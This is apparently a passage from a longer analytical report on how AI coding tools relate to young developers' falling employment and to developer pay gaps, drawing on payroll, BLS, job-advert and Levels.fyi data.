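Payroll records suggest that American firms have been hiring fewer young people for work that AI can do, while mostly keeping the staff they already had. The main evidence comes from ADP, a payroll company whose clients employ more than 26 million people in the United States. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses ADP's records to track between 3.5 and 5 million full-time staff each month at the same firms, from January 2021 to June 2026. It sorts occupations into five groups by how much of the work language models could help with, and compares employment across age groups within each. Software developers are in the group where models could help with the most work.

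Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, the number of 22- to 25-year-olds in the two most exposed groups of jobs fell by about 11%, while the number in the other three groups grew by about 10%. The study's headline figure is a 19% shortfall, because 89 workers for every 100 at the start is 19% fewer than 110. The same calculation with data to July 2025 gave 15%.

Older people in the same occupations did much better. Employment in the two most exposed groups grew by about 10% among people aged 35 to 49, similar to the growth in less exposed work. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries Dashboard*, which is updated monthly, shows the same pattern for software developers alone, with large falls at ages 22 to 25, modest falls in the next-youngest groups and growth among older developers. Tech Times UK's *Is the Entry-Level Tech Job Dying?* (2026) puts the fall in young developers'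 employment at 20%. But Lemire's *The data does not show mass unemployment* (2026) reports that developers of all ages made up a larger share of the American population in 2025 than in 2021.

Firms seem to have made the change by hiring less, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. The share of young workers who left or lost their jobs each year fell after 2022, and it fell at least as much in highly exposed occupations as in barely exposed ones, so the gap between the two groups came from hiring.

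The type of AI use also seems to matter. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used records of conversations with Claude to separate occupations where people mostly delegate tasks to AI from those where they mostly work through tasks with it. Young workers' employment fell in the first group, while employment in the second was flat or rising, especially for experienced staff. This is roughly what the earlier comparison of advice and delegation would lead us to expect.

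It is less clear how far these results apply beyond ADP's clients. In a large national survey covering 2022 to 2024, young people's employment in the most exposed group grew only 2.2 percentage points less than in the least exposed, a difference that could be due to chance. The gap in the ADP data over the same period was 13.2 points. But in professional services, information and finance, where many developers work, the gaps were similar, at 21 points in the survey and 23 in the ADP data.

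### Fewer jobs at about the same pay

While young people's employment diverged by about 20 percentage points, base pay barely changed. Among people who stayed at the same firm, pay after inflation grew a little more slowly in jobs exposed to AI, but this was true at every age. Starting pay for young recruits had no obvious relationship with AI exposure. Base pay excludes bonuses and shares, so firms may have changed total compensation in ways these records would miss.

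Young developers were a slight exception, as their base pay grew somewhat faster than older developers' for a while after 2022. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest this may partly be a composition effect, if firms mainly cut back on hiring lower-paid engineers.

In Autor and Thompson's framework, easier entry into an occupation brings more jobs and lower pay, as it did for stock clerks. Young developers have instead had fewer jobs and roughly the same pay, which does not look like the result of easier entry. AI could have reduced the amount of junior work, which lowers pay, while making the remaining work more demanding, which raises it. Or pay may be slow to adjust because employers are reluctant to cut starting salaries.

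### Firms that adopt AI and firms that do not

ADP's records are anonymous, so nobody can use them to check whether the firms that cut junior hiring are the ones using AI. Seyed Mahdi Hosseini Maasoum and Guy Lichtinger studied this question using American résumés and job adverts. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) reports their finding that junior employment fell sharply at firms that adopted AI, compared with firms that did not, while senior employment hardly changed. The fall was mostly in the occupations most exposed to AI. Adverts for junior posts also listed fewer of the tasks that AI can do. Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger call this seniority-biased technological change, meaning that technology raises demand for senior staff relative to junior staff.

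This study tests AI's effect more directly than a comparison of occupations does, but it has weaknesses. Chandar (2025) points out in *AI and Labor Markets* that it identifies adopters from the text of their job adverts, which probably misses many firms that use AI. Adopters and non-adopters also differed somewhat before adoption. A company already planning to employ fewer juniors might be quicker to buy AI.

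Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard reached a different conclusion in Denmark. They combined official employment records with a survey asking workers whether their employers encouraged AI use. Young workers in exposed occupations fared worse there too, but the decline was no larger at firms that encouraged AI use than at firms that did not. SIEPR reports that AI adoption at Danish firms has changed which tasks workers do and how they spend their time, but has not yet affected employment, hours or earnings.

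If AI caused the fall in junior hiring, we would expect a larger fall at the firms that use AI most, so the Danish result is a serious objection. Chandar suggests that the two studies' results might differ because of the countries, the measures of adoption or the statistical methods. The measure of adoption seems especially important for software. A firm that encourages its staff to try a chatbot counts as an adopter, but it may have changed far less than one that gives whole tasks to coding agents. Firms might also cut junior hiring before they use much AI themselves, because they expect it to improve.

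Firms that adopt AI do not seem to be shrinking overall. Kharazian, Simon and Stevens, whose work SIEPR cites, found that employment grew by 10% in the two years after firms adopted business AI tools, mainly because of growth at the firms that spent most per employee. Growing companies may simply have more money to spend on AI. A firm can expand and still hire fewer juniors, so this finding does not contradict Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger.

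### A slowdown that began before ChatGPT

Two Google economists, Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026), make the most detailed case against blaming AI. In *Looking for the Ladder*, they found that American job adverts in the occupations most exposed to AI peaked in March and April 2022, more than six months before ChatGPT. Almost half of the fall in employment among young software engineers and customer service workers had happened by June 2023. OpenAI had released the interface for building ChatGPT's technology into other software only in March 2023, and its version for large companies did not arrive until August. For AI to have caused that early fall, firms would have had to redesign their work around an unreliable chatbot within months.

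Iscenko and Curto Millet blame interest rates instead. The US Federal Reserve raised rates by more than five percentage points between March 2022 and the summer of 2023 (Axios, *The Fed may have crushed entry-level jobs more than AI*, 2026). Iscenko and Curto Millet consider information, finance, and professional and technical services especially sensitive to borrowing costs. About 38% of people in the occupations most exposed to AI work in these industries, compared with less than 2% of people in the least exposed occupations.

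A general hiring freeze could look like discrimination against the young. Suppose 100 developers start work at 22 each year and nobody quits before retirement, so 400 are aged 22 to 25. If firms hire nobody for a year, the 25-year-olds turn 26, no new 22-year-olds replace them, and only 300 are left in the group. The youngest group shrinks by 25% without any dismissals, while older groups stay the same size because younger colleagues age into them.

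By the same arithmetic, a single permanent cut in hiring in 2022 could keep reducing young developers' employment until about 2026. If firms went from hiring 100 developers a year to 80, the group aged 22 to 25 would fall from 400 to 380 after one year, then to 360, 340 and 320. Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that interest rates are a poor explanation because the gap kept growing long after rates had peaked, but some of that growth might be a delayed result of the original cut. Even so, the group would have started growing again if firms had returned to hiring 100 people a year, so something must have kept hiring low.

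Brynjolfsson and colleagues also show, in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), that the occupations most sensitive to interest rates, such as construction, tend to be less exposed to AI. When they allow for this sensitivity, a gap of about 18 percentage points remains between the most and least exposed young workers. But the estimates of sensitivity come from before 2020 and mainly reflect industries that make physical goods, so they may not capture how higher rates affected software companies that relied on investors' money.

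Technology firms may also have hired too many people during the pandemic and then cut back. Among young workers, the most exposed occupations gained about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed in 2020. They have since lost about 30 points, so a return to normal would explain less than half of the fall. A change in American tax law in 2022 may also have discouraged hiring, because companies could no longer deduct the full cost of software development immediately.

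Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested these explanations by excluding technology firms and, separately, all computer occupations. The gap hardly changed, which is good evidence that the problem extends well beyond software but weak evidence about software itself. Over-hiring and the tax change could still explain much of what happened to young developers, even if AI explains what happened to young customer service staff. Brynjolfsson and colleagues accept that several factors caused the steep fall among young developers.

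Remote work could also have reduced junior hiring, because beginners may learn less when their colleagues are elsewhere. Peter Lambert and Yannick Schindler found that remote work accounted for the decline in junior hiring in jobs exposed to AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tried to repeat the analysis with payroll data and got the opposite result. AI exposure still predicted the decline, and remote work did not. The results most likely differ because Lambert and Schindler used online professional profiles and job adverts. With either method, the two effects are hard to separate for developers, because their work is both highly exposed to AI and easy to do from home.

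Comparing young workers within the same company removes the most alternative explanations, because a company in trouble will probably cut hiring across all jobs. The November 2025 version of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* reports that employment of young workers in jobs exposed to AI fell 16% relative to young workers in other jobs at the same company. Brynjolfsson and colleagues later reported that this decline became significant only in 2024 and that other factors probably caused at least part of the earlier fall. This timing makes AI a more plausible cause, since the tools were much better by then.

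But the within-firm result has since become weaker. For the August 2026 version, Brynjolfsson and colleagues improved how they match job titles to occupations. With the study's original rules for choosing firms, the estimated decline in the most exposed group is now about 5%, too small to distinguish from zero. Looser rules give about 7%, which is statistically significant. The estimate for the second most exposed group has held up better, but developers are in the most exposed group.

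Education raises a similar doubt. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjust for how many graduates each occupation employs, the gap falls from 18 percentage points to 9. Perhaps something other than AI hurt graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. Or perhaps AI is best at what people learn at university, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's effect.

The overall job market has also been hard on beginners. The St. Louis Fed's *It's (Still) the Business Cycle* (2026) describes a "low-hire, low-fire" economy, in which workers keep their jobs but job seekers struggle to find one. The Economic Innovation Group's *AI and Young-adult Jobs* finds that, at every level of education, employment rates have grown more slowly for young adults than for other workers. AI is unlikely to be the main reason, because many of those young people do work that AI barely affects.

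There is strong evidence that young developers have had more trouble getting hired, but only moderate evidence that AI is the reason. AI probably explains little of the fall in hiring before 2024. It could explain a good deal of what has happened since, though economists have not yet convincingly separated its effect from other causes.

### The rebound in job adverts

Employers have started to advertise more software jobs again. Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, found that American software development adverts rose by almost 15% between late February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Code, and mid-2026, while adverts for all jobs fell by 7%. Software adverts were still about 27.5% below their pre-pandemic level.

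The rebound counts against the prediction that agents would reduce demand for developers as soon as they became useful. It fits better with Narayanan and Kapoor's view that customers order more software when it gets cheaper. But it could also be an ordinary recovery from an unusually low point. Adverts are also only weak evidence of jobs, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that AI may encourage employers to post more vacancies that they have little intention of filling.

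Senior roles made up 71% of the net rise in software adverts between May 2025 and May 2026, and jobs with AI in the title made up 37%, with some jobs in both groups. Senior roles were already a large majority of software adverts, so the 71% does not by itself show a sharp turn towards experienced people. In the first quarter of 2026, senior roles accounted for 69.3% of software adverts and entry-level roles for 4.5%, according to Indeed Hiring Lab.

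Suppose employers had 1,000 software adverts and added 150, of which 71% were for senior roles. If senior roles then made up 69.3% of the total, their number would have grown by about 15% and the number of other roles by about 14%. Assuming both percentages define seniority in the same way, the rebound has mostly preserved the existing mix of roles. It has restored little of the access that beginners had lost, and hasn't reduced it much further.

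The bigger change in the seniority mix came earlier. Between 2019 and 2025, the senior share of technology adverts rose by 9 percentage points, while the mid-level share fell by 7.7 points and the entry-level share by just over one. Indeed's mid-level category typically means two to four years of experience, which roughly matches the developers Phoenix expected to suffer. The mid-level decline comes closer than any other hiring data to supporting the title of Herrengt's essay.

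But the comparison starts three years before ChatGPT, so AI can't be responsible for all of the shift. The shift is also smaller in adverts collected by Lightcast, which classifies seniority differently and covers many occupations besides software. Using these adverts, Iscenko and Curto Millet found that junior and senior roles in the most exposed occupations had fallen roughly in parallel since spring 2022, and that junior adverts stabilised sooner.

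British employers have followed a similar path. By the summer of 2026, they were advertising about 10% fewer jobs overall than in January 2025, but software adverts had risen by 14%, mostly for senior roles and roles directly linked to AI. Anghel (2026), in *AI is creating a two-speed jobs market in the UK, Indeed says*, quotes the Indeed economist Jack Kennedy, who says the bar is rising for people at the start of their careers, meaning that employers increasingly want either specialist AI skills or a lot of experience. This differs slightly from Herrengt's bar, which depends on what the best model can do. Chandar also cites work by Bouke Klein Teeselink showing that entry-level hiring in Britain had fallen at firms and in occupations exposed to AI.

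### When experience was the disadvantage

Not long ago, researchers had more reason to worry about older technology workers than younger ones. In *Earnings Dynamics, Changing Job Skills, and STEM Careers*, Deming and Noray (2020) described how workers become more valuable as they learn on the job, but less valuable as their old skills go out of date. They used job adverts from 2007 to 2019 to measure how quickly employers' requirements changed. Graduates in subjects such as computer science and engineering began with a large pay advantage over other graduates, but it shrank quickly as they got older. Many moved into occupations where skills changed more slowly.

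Young developers are the ones who have lost ground since 2022, even though AI is rapidly changing developers' work. Rapid technological change should in theory help them, because a new graduate who has just learned a new tool can compete with a programmer who spent ten years mastering the one it replaced.

One explanation is that AI now supplies the kind of knowledge that used to give graduates their advantage. Brynjolfsson and colleagues distinguish codified knowledge, which can be learned from books and documentation, from tacit knowledge, which comes from practice. The details of a new programming framework are codified, so an experienced developer who has never used it can ask an agent to write the code. Knowing which parts of a ten-year-old payment system are dangerous to change is mostly tacit, and a new graduate can't get it from an agent as easily.

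*No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), in which Brynjolfsson and colleagues summarise their latest results, gives some support for this. Young people's employment fell in occupations that rely heavily on codified knowledge, while experienced people's employment grew in those that rely on tacit knowledge. Once the researchers allow for how many graduates an occupation employs, the fall for young people is no longer statistically significant, but the growth for experienced people still is.

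The reversal may also be smaller than it looks. Deming and Noray studied how pay changes over a career, whereas the recent evidence is mostly about employment. Experienced developers' skills could be losing value without affecting employment figures, because firms are keeping the people they have. The old pattern could also return if younger developers learn to work with agents faster than older ones do.

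### Young developers and weak developers

Herrengt's argument is about skill, but payroll records show workers' ages, not how skilled they are. Age is an imperfect measure of skill, since some 23-year-olds are excellent developers and some people with twenty years of experience would not notice a badly chosen data model. A fall in young people's employment is evidence for Herrengt's claim about a hiring bar only if employers are rejecting them because they do the work worse than the best AI model.

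Employers may not know which applicants can improve on what the best AI model produces. Suppose that 40 out of 100 new graduates can, and 80 out of 100 experienced applicants. If interviews don't reliably identify them, a cautious firm will hire only experienced people. It will turn away 40 capable graduates and still employ some experienced developers who can't improve on the model's output. The payroll data would look much as they do now, even though the firm would be selecting more for experience than for skill.

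The employment of older developers is also hard to interpret. If firms have required more skill since 2022, some older developers should no longer meet the standard, but their employment has grown. Perhaps nearly all of them are still good enough. Or perhaps firms apply the higher standard only to new applicants, which is easy when few people are leaving. In that case, a weak developer who already has a job could be more secure than a strong graduate who is still looking for one.

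A direct test of the bar would measure how much each applicant adds to the best available model and record who gets hired. If Herrengt is right, strong graduates should do well on it and get jobs, while weak developers of any age should struggle to change employers. If strong graduates can't get jobs either, the barrier is experience, even for applicants who are better than the model.

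## Developer pay records before and since AI coding tools

In the 1990s, a few people at American software companies already earned many times as much as their colleagues. *Reaching for the Stars* (Andersson, Freedman and colleagues, 2006) examined pay records from 688 software firms in ten states, covering roughly 1992 to 2001. Unusually for the time, these records included bonuses and gains from stock options, which are rights to buy company shares at a fixed price.

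The 2000 census did not capture this extra income well, and its 90/50 ratio for software publishing was 2.0, slightly lower than the 2.2 for all industries. In the employers' records, the ratio was about 1.8 when people started a job and 3.3 when the researchers last saw them in it. These records aren't strictly comparable with the census because they cover only people who ended up on at least $50,000 a year. But the tenth of workers with the highest final pay had median pay of about $81,000 when they joined and $671,000 at the end, and a survey of salaries would probably have missed most of that increase.

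### Why a games company pays more for a star

Andersson and colleagues wanted to know which software companies pay most for talent. They used a model by the economist Edward Lazear in which a star is somebody who is good at choosing projects. A project is good with probability P, in which case it earns the company X. Otherwise it is bad and loses Y. An employee backs a good project with probability H and a bad one with probability H′, so the expected profit from each idea is:

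P × H × X − (1 − P) × H′ × Y

A star is more likely than an ordinary employee to back a good project, by an amount α, and less likely to back a bad one by the same amount. Employing the star therefore adds:

α × [P × X + (1 − P) × Y]

The paper prints a minus sign inside the brackets, but its definitions imply a plus, as does its argument that stars are worth more where failures cost more.

Suppose half of all ideas are good. An ordinary employee backs 60% of the good ones and 40% of the bad ones, while a star backs 70% and 30%.

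| | Games company | Database company |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from a good project | $40 million | $20 million |
| Loss from a bad project | $40 million | $10 million |
| Expected profit per idea with an ordinary employee | $4 million | $4 million |
| Expected profit per idea with a star | $8 million | $5.5 million |
| Value of the star | $4 million | $1.5 million |

Both companies do equally well with ordinary staff, but the games company can afford to pay far more for a star because more depends on each choice.

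To test this, Andersson and colleagues divided software into 30 product lines and measured how unevenly revenue was spread among the firms selling each. In games, a firm at the 90th percentile had about 3.7 times as much revenue per worker as the median firm. In database software it had about 1.7 times as much. They scored each firm by the kinds of software it sold, so a firm did not get a high score just because its own products had succeeded. They then estimated what otherwise similar workers would earn at firms selling each kind of software, in 2001 dollars:

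| Predicted annual pay | Database software | Games |
|---|---|---|
| Median, on joining | $54,394 | $61,023 |
| 90th percentile, on joining | $94,845 | $118,184 |
| Median, experienced staff | $80,285 | $107,581 |
| 90th percentile, experienced staff | $195,047 | $437,573 |
| 90/50 ratio, experienced staff | 2.4 | 4.1 |

Experienced workers earned about a third more in games than in database software at the median, and more than twice as much at the 90th percentile. Pay gaps within firms were also wider where the possible payoffs were larger, especially at big firms, so the highest earners often had much lower-paid colleagues.

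Some of these people may have been lucky with their options. When Andersson and colleagues measured pay a year earlier, before most people had cashed in, the effect at the 90th percentile shrank by about a quarter but remained large. They also controlled for each firm's actual revenue per worker. The evidence that the firms were choosing more talented people is weaker. At the median, people who joined firms with large possible payoffs had already earned more in their previous jobs, as we would expect if they were more able. At the 90th percentile, where the theory predicts the strongest effect, this difference was too small to distinguish from chance once the researchers controlled for other firm characteristics.

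About 4% of the workers ended up earning more than $1 million a year, and over 95% of their pay growth came while they stayed at a firm rather than from changing jobs. Options typically took four years to vest fully, so leaving early was expensive. The period also includes the dot-com boom, and some of these high earnings presumably owed as much to share prices as to judgement.

Coding agents could raise or lower a star's value. If they make a failed project cheaper, choosing well becomes less important. In the example, cutting the games company's loss from $40 million to $10 million reduces the star's value from $4 million to $2.5 million. But cheaper software may mean more products competing for the same customers, with bigger rewards for the few that succeed. If a good project earned $70 million instead of $40 million, and the loss stayed at $10 million, the star would be worth $4 million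 again.

### Gaps between employers

A developer can also earn much more by working for a richer employer. Orosz's three tiers of employer describe this well. He set them out in 2021, before the AI coding tool Copilot went on sale, using salaries in the Netherlands and elsewhere in Europe.

Official American figures show a similar pattern, even though they exclude stock. In May 2023, developers' salaries averaged $215,840 in the industry group that includes web search companies, according to Vault, a careers publisher that cites the US Department of Labor. That average was higher than the salaries of 90% of American developers. Social networks and streaming services paid an average of $180,570, and "taxi and limousine services", which presumably means ride-hailing apps, paid $187,550.

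Some of these gaps were already growing before ChatGPT. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, average pay for developers and testers at makers of computers and related equipment rose from $131,750 in May 2019 to $145,800 a year later. That was an increase of nearly 11%, compared with 2.4% across all industries. Average pay in the San Jose area, which covers much of Silicon Valley, rose by 8%.

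Developer pay at search companies and social networks also seems to have risen faster than developer pay overall. In 2019 the Bureau counted these companies under "other information services", where developers and testers earned an average of $125,890. It later changed its industry categories, so the comparison with 2023 is rough, but average pay in 2023 was at least 43% higher in both of the new categories that include these companies. The median for all developers rose by about 23% over the same four years. AI coding tools can have contributed very little to this difference, because most of the survey responses behind the May 2023 estimates date from November 2022 or earlier.

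Two employers' average salaries can differ because one pays a higher premium for the same workers or because the two hire different kinds of people. Song, Price and colleagues studied both causes across the American economy in *Firming Up Inequality* (2019), using earnings records from 1978 to 2013. About two-thirds of the growth in earnings inequality was between firms and a third was within them. Inequality between firms grew because highly paid people became more likely to work with each other and at firms that paid everybody well. The differences in what firms paid the same workers did not, on the whole, widen.

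If software has followed the same pattern, a developer who moves from an insurer to a search company should expect a smaller raise than the gap in average pay suggests, because part of that gap exists because the search company employs people who would be well paid elsewhere. Pay also varies by location. Developers in Washington State, where Amazon and Microsoft have their headquarters, earned an average of $210,937 in 2024, 37% above the national average for developers, according to Data USA, a site that presents public statistics. Some of the extra pay probably went towards rent in Seattle.

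### Official salaries from 2019 to 2025

Pay is more equal among software developers than among American workers overall. Data USA gives a Gini coefficient of 0.308 for developers' wages in 2024, compared with 0.474 for all workers. The Gini coefficient measures inequality, from 0 if everyone earns the same to 1 if one person earns everything. A single occupation is nearly always more equal than a whole economy, which includes both surgeons and cleaners, so the trend in developers' pay over time is more informative than this comparison.

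The table gives official salary percentiles for five years. The 2023 figures come from My Next Move's *Local Salary Info for Software Developers*, which republishes official data, and the latest figures come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Software Developers, Quality Assurance Analysts, and Testers*. The ratios are calculated from the salaries.

| | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile | 90/50 ratio | 90/10 ratio |
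|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2019, including testers | $64,240 | $107,510 | $164,590 | 1.53 | 2.56 |
| May 2020, including testers | $65,210 | $110,140 | $170,100 | 1.54 | 2.61 |
| May 2022 | $71,280 | $127,260 | $198,100 | 1.56 | 2.78 |
| May 2023 | $77,020 | $132,270 | $208,620 | 1.58 | 2.71 |
| May 2025 | $82,460 | $135,980 | $214,670 | 1.58 | 2.60 |

The most useful comparison is between the Bureau of Labor Statistics estimates for May 2022 and May 2025. Both cover developers alone, and they share no survey answers. The bureau collected all the answers for the 2022 estimates before ChatGPT's release, and those for the 2025 estimates from November 2022 onwards.

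Between 2022 and 2025, the 90/50 ratio rose only slightly. If it had stayed at its 2022 level, a developer at the 90th percentile would have earned about $3,000 (1.4%) less in 2025. All of the increase had appeared by the May 2023 figures, which were still based mostly on survey answers collected before ChatGPT's release.

The 90/10 pay ratio fell, as pay rose by 16% at the 10th percentile, 7% at the median and 8% at the 90th percentile. Consumer prices rose by about 10%, so the buying power of salaries rose at the 10th percentile and fell at the median and the 90th percentile.

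The fall in the 90/10 ratio could reflect the loss of junior jobs rather than relative pay gains for weaker developers. Suppose employers in 2022 had stopped employing the lowest-paid 3% of developers and left all other salaries unchanged. The new 10th percentile would be close to the old 13th, which was about $75,900, assuming salaries were evenly spaced between the published percentiles. The 90/10 ratio would fall from 2.78 to about 2.6, almost exactly its 2025 level.

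Nobody has measured whether the real figure was close to 3%. Young developers' employment at ADP's clients fell by about a fifth, but young developers are a minority of the occupation and not all of them are badly paid. Employers may also have raised their lowest salaries to keep up with inflation. Still, removing so few people would be enough to produce the fall in the 90/10 ratio, so the fall is poor evidence that AI helped weaker developers catch up. Removing them would also have lowered the 90/50 ratio to about 1.54, so top salaries may have pulled away from the middle slightly more than the published figures suggest.

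Like the payroll records, the faster growth at the bottom counts against the idea that AI has made the occupation much easier to enter.

### Developers, programmers and testers

The pay gap between developers and software testers has changed more than the pay gap among developers. Around 2021, the median developer earned 23% more than the median tester, according to CollegeGrad's *Software Developers, Quality Assurance Analysts, and Testers*, a careers page that reprints government figures. In BLS figures, the difference had reached 30% by May 2024 and was the same a year later. Between 2021 and 2025, tester jobs fell by about 4%, from 196,300 to 187,600, while developer jobs rose by about 20%.

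In Autor and Thompson's framework, an occupation whose pay and employment both fall relative to other occupations has probably lost tasks. Software testing is a plausible example, since developers can now have an AI model write many of the tests. But most of the change in relative pay came before agents came into practical use, and companies had other reasons to cut testing, such as a shift to having developers check their own work.

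CollegeGrad also gives $168,570 as developers' pay at the 90th percentile in 2021, which would mean that it jumped by 17.5% the following year while the median rose by 5.4%. Estimates that pool three years of survey answers shouldn't change so suddenly, so the main table omits 2021. The medians look more plausible.

Programmers had a median salary of $100,390 in May 2025, 26% less than developers.

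### What the official figures miss

These salaries exclude profit-sharing payments as well as company shares, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *OES Pay Terms*, an archived list of definitions for the wage survey. The official 90/50 ratio of 1.58 is therefore a reasonable guide to base pay but probably considerably understates the gap in total compensation.

The survey's methods may also smooth out differences between employers. About a third of the workplaces BLS contacts don't respond. According to the BLS technical note, BLS fills the gaps with data from about ten similar workplaces that responded, matched by industry, area, size and other characteristics. If an unusually generous start-up ignores the survey, BLS will estimate its developers' pay from more ordinary firms nearby. Where employers don't supply exact wages, BLS sorts workers into 12 broad pay bands, which are unlikely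 to show small changes at the top.

The official record so far is also of little use for studying agents, which came into practical use just as the last of these answers were due. It covers a period when developers mostly used assistants, the tools for which experiments give the least reason to expect wider gaps.

### What engineers report about their own pay

Levels.fyi, a website where technology workers submit their own pay, has more recent figures that include shares and bonuses. In an August 2026 analysis, it found that the 90/50 ratio had risen over two years from 1.99 to 2.06 among all software engineers, and from 2.06 to 2.23 among AI engineers, who build AI systems.

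Pay for software engineers at the 90th percentile rose from 1.99 to 2.06 times the median. Among AI engineers, the ratio rose from 2.06 to 2.23. These figures show a clearer widening than the official data, but it is still modest for software engineers as a whole.

Over roughly the same period, from late 2024 to mid-2026, the typical pay premium for specialising in AI fell from 1.34 times to 1.29 times, according to Levels.fyi. If this compares the median AI engineer with the median software engineer, an AI engineer at the 90th percentile went from earning about 2.76 times as much as the median software engineer (2.06 × 1.34) to about 2.88 times as much (2.23 × 1.29). On that basis, the 90th-percentile AI engineer gained about 4% relative to the median software engineer, while the median AI engineer lost about 4%. About half of the widening among AI engineers therefore came from the top moving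 ahead and half from the middle slipping back.

Median pay for AI engineers may have slipped because the job title now covers more kinds of work. A few years ago, an AI engineer usually trained models, but now the title may go to a developer who adds a chatbot to a payroll product. As more ordinary jobs get the title, its median pay falls even if nobody takes a pay cut, and the gap between the median and the top grows.

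An earlier Levels.fyi report, covering the third quarter of 2025, found a growing premium among more senior engineers. According to AI Tech Connect, AI engineers at staff level, a rank above senior engineer, earned 18.7% more than other staff engineers, up from 15.8% in 2024. The overall premium can fall even as this one grows, for example if most newcomers to AI work are junior. The smaller premium among people at the same level also suggests that part of the overall premium reflects rank. Even this comparison doesn't hold the employer constant, and the companies that hire many senior AI engineers tend to pay everyone well.

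AI Tech Connect also puts average total compensation for American AI engineers at about $245,000 and the median at $260,000 or more. A few very high earners normally pull the average above the median, so these second-hand figures probably come from different samples and need to be treated carefully.

### Who submits their pay

Engineers choose whether to report their pay to Levels.fyi, so those who do probably aren't typical. People at large technology companies have more reason to use the site, because it helps them compare offers and negotiate. Someone whose employer has one pay scale and no shares has less to gain from it. This self-selection, along with the site's inclusion of shares in pay, may partly explain why its 90/50 ratio is so much higher than the official one.

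A constant bias would not matter much for measuring a trend, but the mix of people submitting their pay can change. The 90/50 ratio is especially sensitive to such changes when pay falls into tiers. For example, if 100 people submit their pay, 60 might earn $120,000 at local firms, 32 might earn $180,000 at stronger firms and 8 might earn $360,000 at the richest firms. The 90th percentile is then $180,000, and the 90/50 ratio is 1.5. If the next year's submissions include four more people from the richest firms and four fewer from the middle group, the 90th percentile rises to $360,000 and the ratio doubles to 3, even though no employer has changed its pay.

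Real salaries are less neatly grouped, so the ratio would not jump like this. But a slight change in who submitted their pay could explain the small rise from 1.99 to 2.06 among all software engineers. The rise among AI engineers is larger and harder to dismiss, although changes in what that job title means affect it more.

Shares also make pay records harder to interpret. An engineer at a public company can look up what a grant is worth, but at a private start-up nobody knows until someone buys the shares. If investors become enthusiastic about AI companies, the reported compensation of people who work there rises at once, even though some of that money may never reach them.

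### Tools, investment or employers?

AI tools, heavy investment in AI companies and older differences between employers could all widen pay gaps, but each should affect different people.

If coding tools were the main cause, the pay gap should be widening among developers generally, because most of them now use the tools. It should be widening at insurers and hospitals as well as at AI companies, and most of the growth should have come since agents became useful. So far, the records show little evidence of this. Official salary data, which cover employers of every kind, had almost the same 90/50 ratio in 2025 as in 2023. The widening that Levels.fyi found is more than twice as large among engineers who build AI as among software engineers overall. AI engineers may use the tools more skilfully than others, but that is unlikely to explain most of the difference.

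The investment boom fits better with where pay gaps widened. Venture-backed start-ups were offering software engineers a median base salary of $200,000, up 25% since 2022, according to Levels.fyi data reported in Fortune (2026). That is slightly more than the 90th percentile of pay for all American developers in May 2022. The official median for developers rose only 7% from 2022 to 2025. Some new computer science graduates were getting offers above $300,000, more than three and a half times the official 10th percentile for developers in 2025.

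These offers went to people whom well-funded companies badly wanted, so they are weak evidence about graduates in general. They are consistent with the fall in junior hiring if a small group of start-ups competes for the most promising graduates while most other employers hire fewer. The leading AI labs pay even more and compete for the same people.

Investors' money can raise developers' pay even when their productivity hasn't changed. A start-up that has just raised $100 million may pay an engineer $200,000 because it needs to build something before its rivals do. In Andersson and colleagues' terms, the company expects a very large payoff, X. If that payoff never comes, the salary was a poor investment, but it still appears in that year's pay records as a premium for talent.

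Differences between employers explain much of how wide the pay gaps are, but less of why they have grown since 2022. Pay at search companies, computer makers and other Silicon Valley companies was already rising faster than elsewhere before generative AI. In May 2025 the median developer at a software publisher earned a salary of $164,550, compared with $132,050 at the consultancies and contractors that the Bureau calls computer systems design, which employ the most developers. The other big employers, including manufacturers and financial companies, all paid medians of about $136,000. A developer's choice between these employers can easily matter more for salary than any effect AI has had on the 90/50 ratio.

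Employers and investment aren't fully separate, since the richest technology companies are also among the biggest investors in AI. When AI raises their share prices, their engineers' total compensation rises too, even for engineers whose work has nothing to do with AI.

On balance, the records suggest that the gap in base pay between the middle and the top of the occupation has widened slightly, mostly before ChatGPT could have had much effect. The gap in total compensation appears to have widened somewhat more since 2024, most likely because of the AI boom. Coding tools could still affect pay among ordinary developers later, since the studies of finished work suggest that agents had raised output only modestly, and employers adjust salaries slowly. The disappearance of the lowest-paid jobs could also be hiding an effect that has already occurred.

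A fall in investment would help distinguish the explanations. Many of the options that made software workers rich in the 1990s lost their value when the dot-com boom ended. If AI companies similarly ran short of money, start-up offers and the value of engineers' shares would fall quickly. A pay gap that existed because some developers get much more out of agents than others would probably survive, since those developers would still be worth more to employers.

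## Researchers at leading AI labs

The market for people who build the leading AI models looks more like winner-take-most than any other technical labour market. According to Fore (2026), in *As AI threatens to replace tech jobs, startups are desperate*, companies compete hardest for fewer than 1,000 research scientists. A few of these scientists have reportedly had offers worth more than $100 million, while American computer science graduates could expect to start on about $81,500 in 2026.

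Top pay in the field was rising long before those offers. Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026), in *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*, linked the publications of 42,000 AI researchers to American payroll records. Between 2001 and 2021, inflation-adjusted pay at the 99th percentile rose from $595,000 to $1.94 million among researchers in industry, but only from $301,000 to $392,000 among those at universities. The figures exclude unexercised stock options, so they probably understate top pay in industry. Most of the rise came after 2010, as neural networks began to beat older methods at recognising images. AI coding tools hardly existed then, so they can't have caused it.

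### Meta's offers in 2025

In 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of the data company Scale AI and put Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, in charge of a new unit, Meta Superintelligence Labs. Wang and Mark Zuckerberg then began recruiting researchers from rival labs (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast that Meta was offering his staff signing bonuses of $100 million, and more than that in yearly pay.

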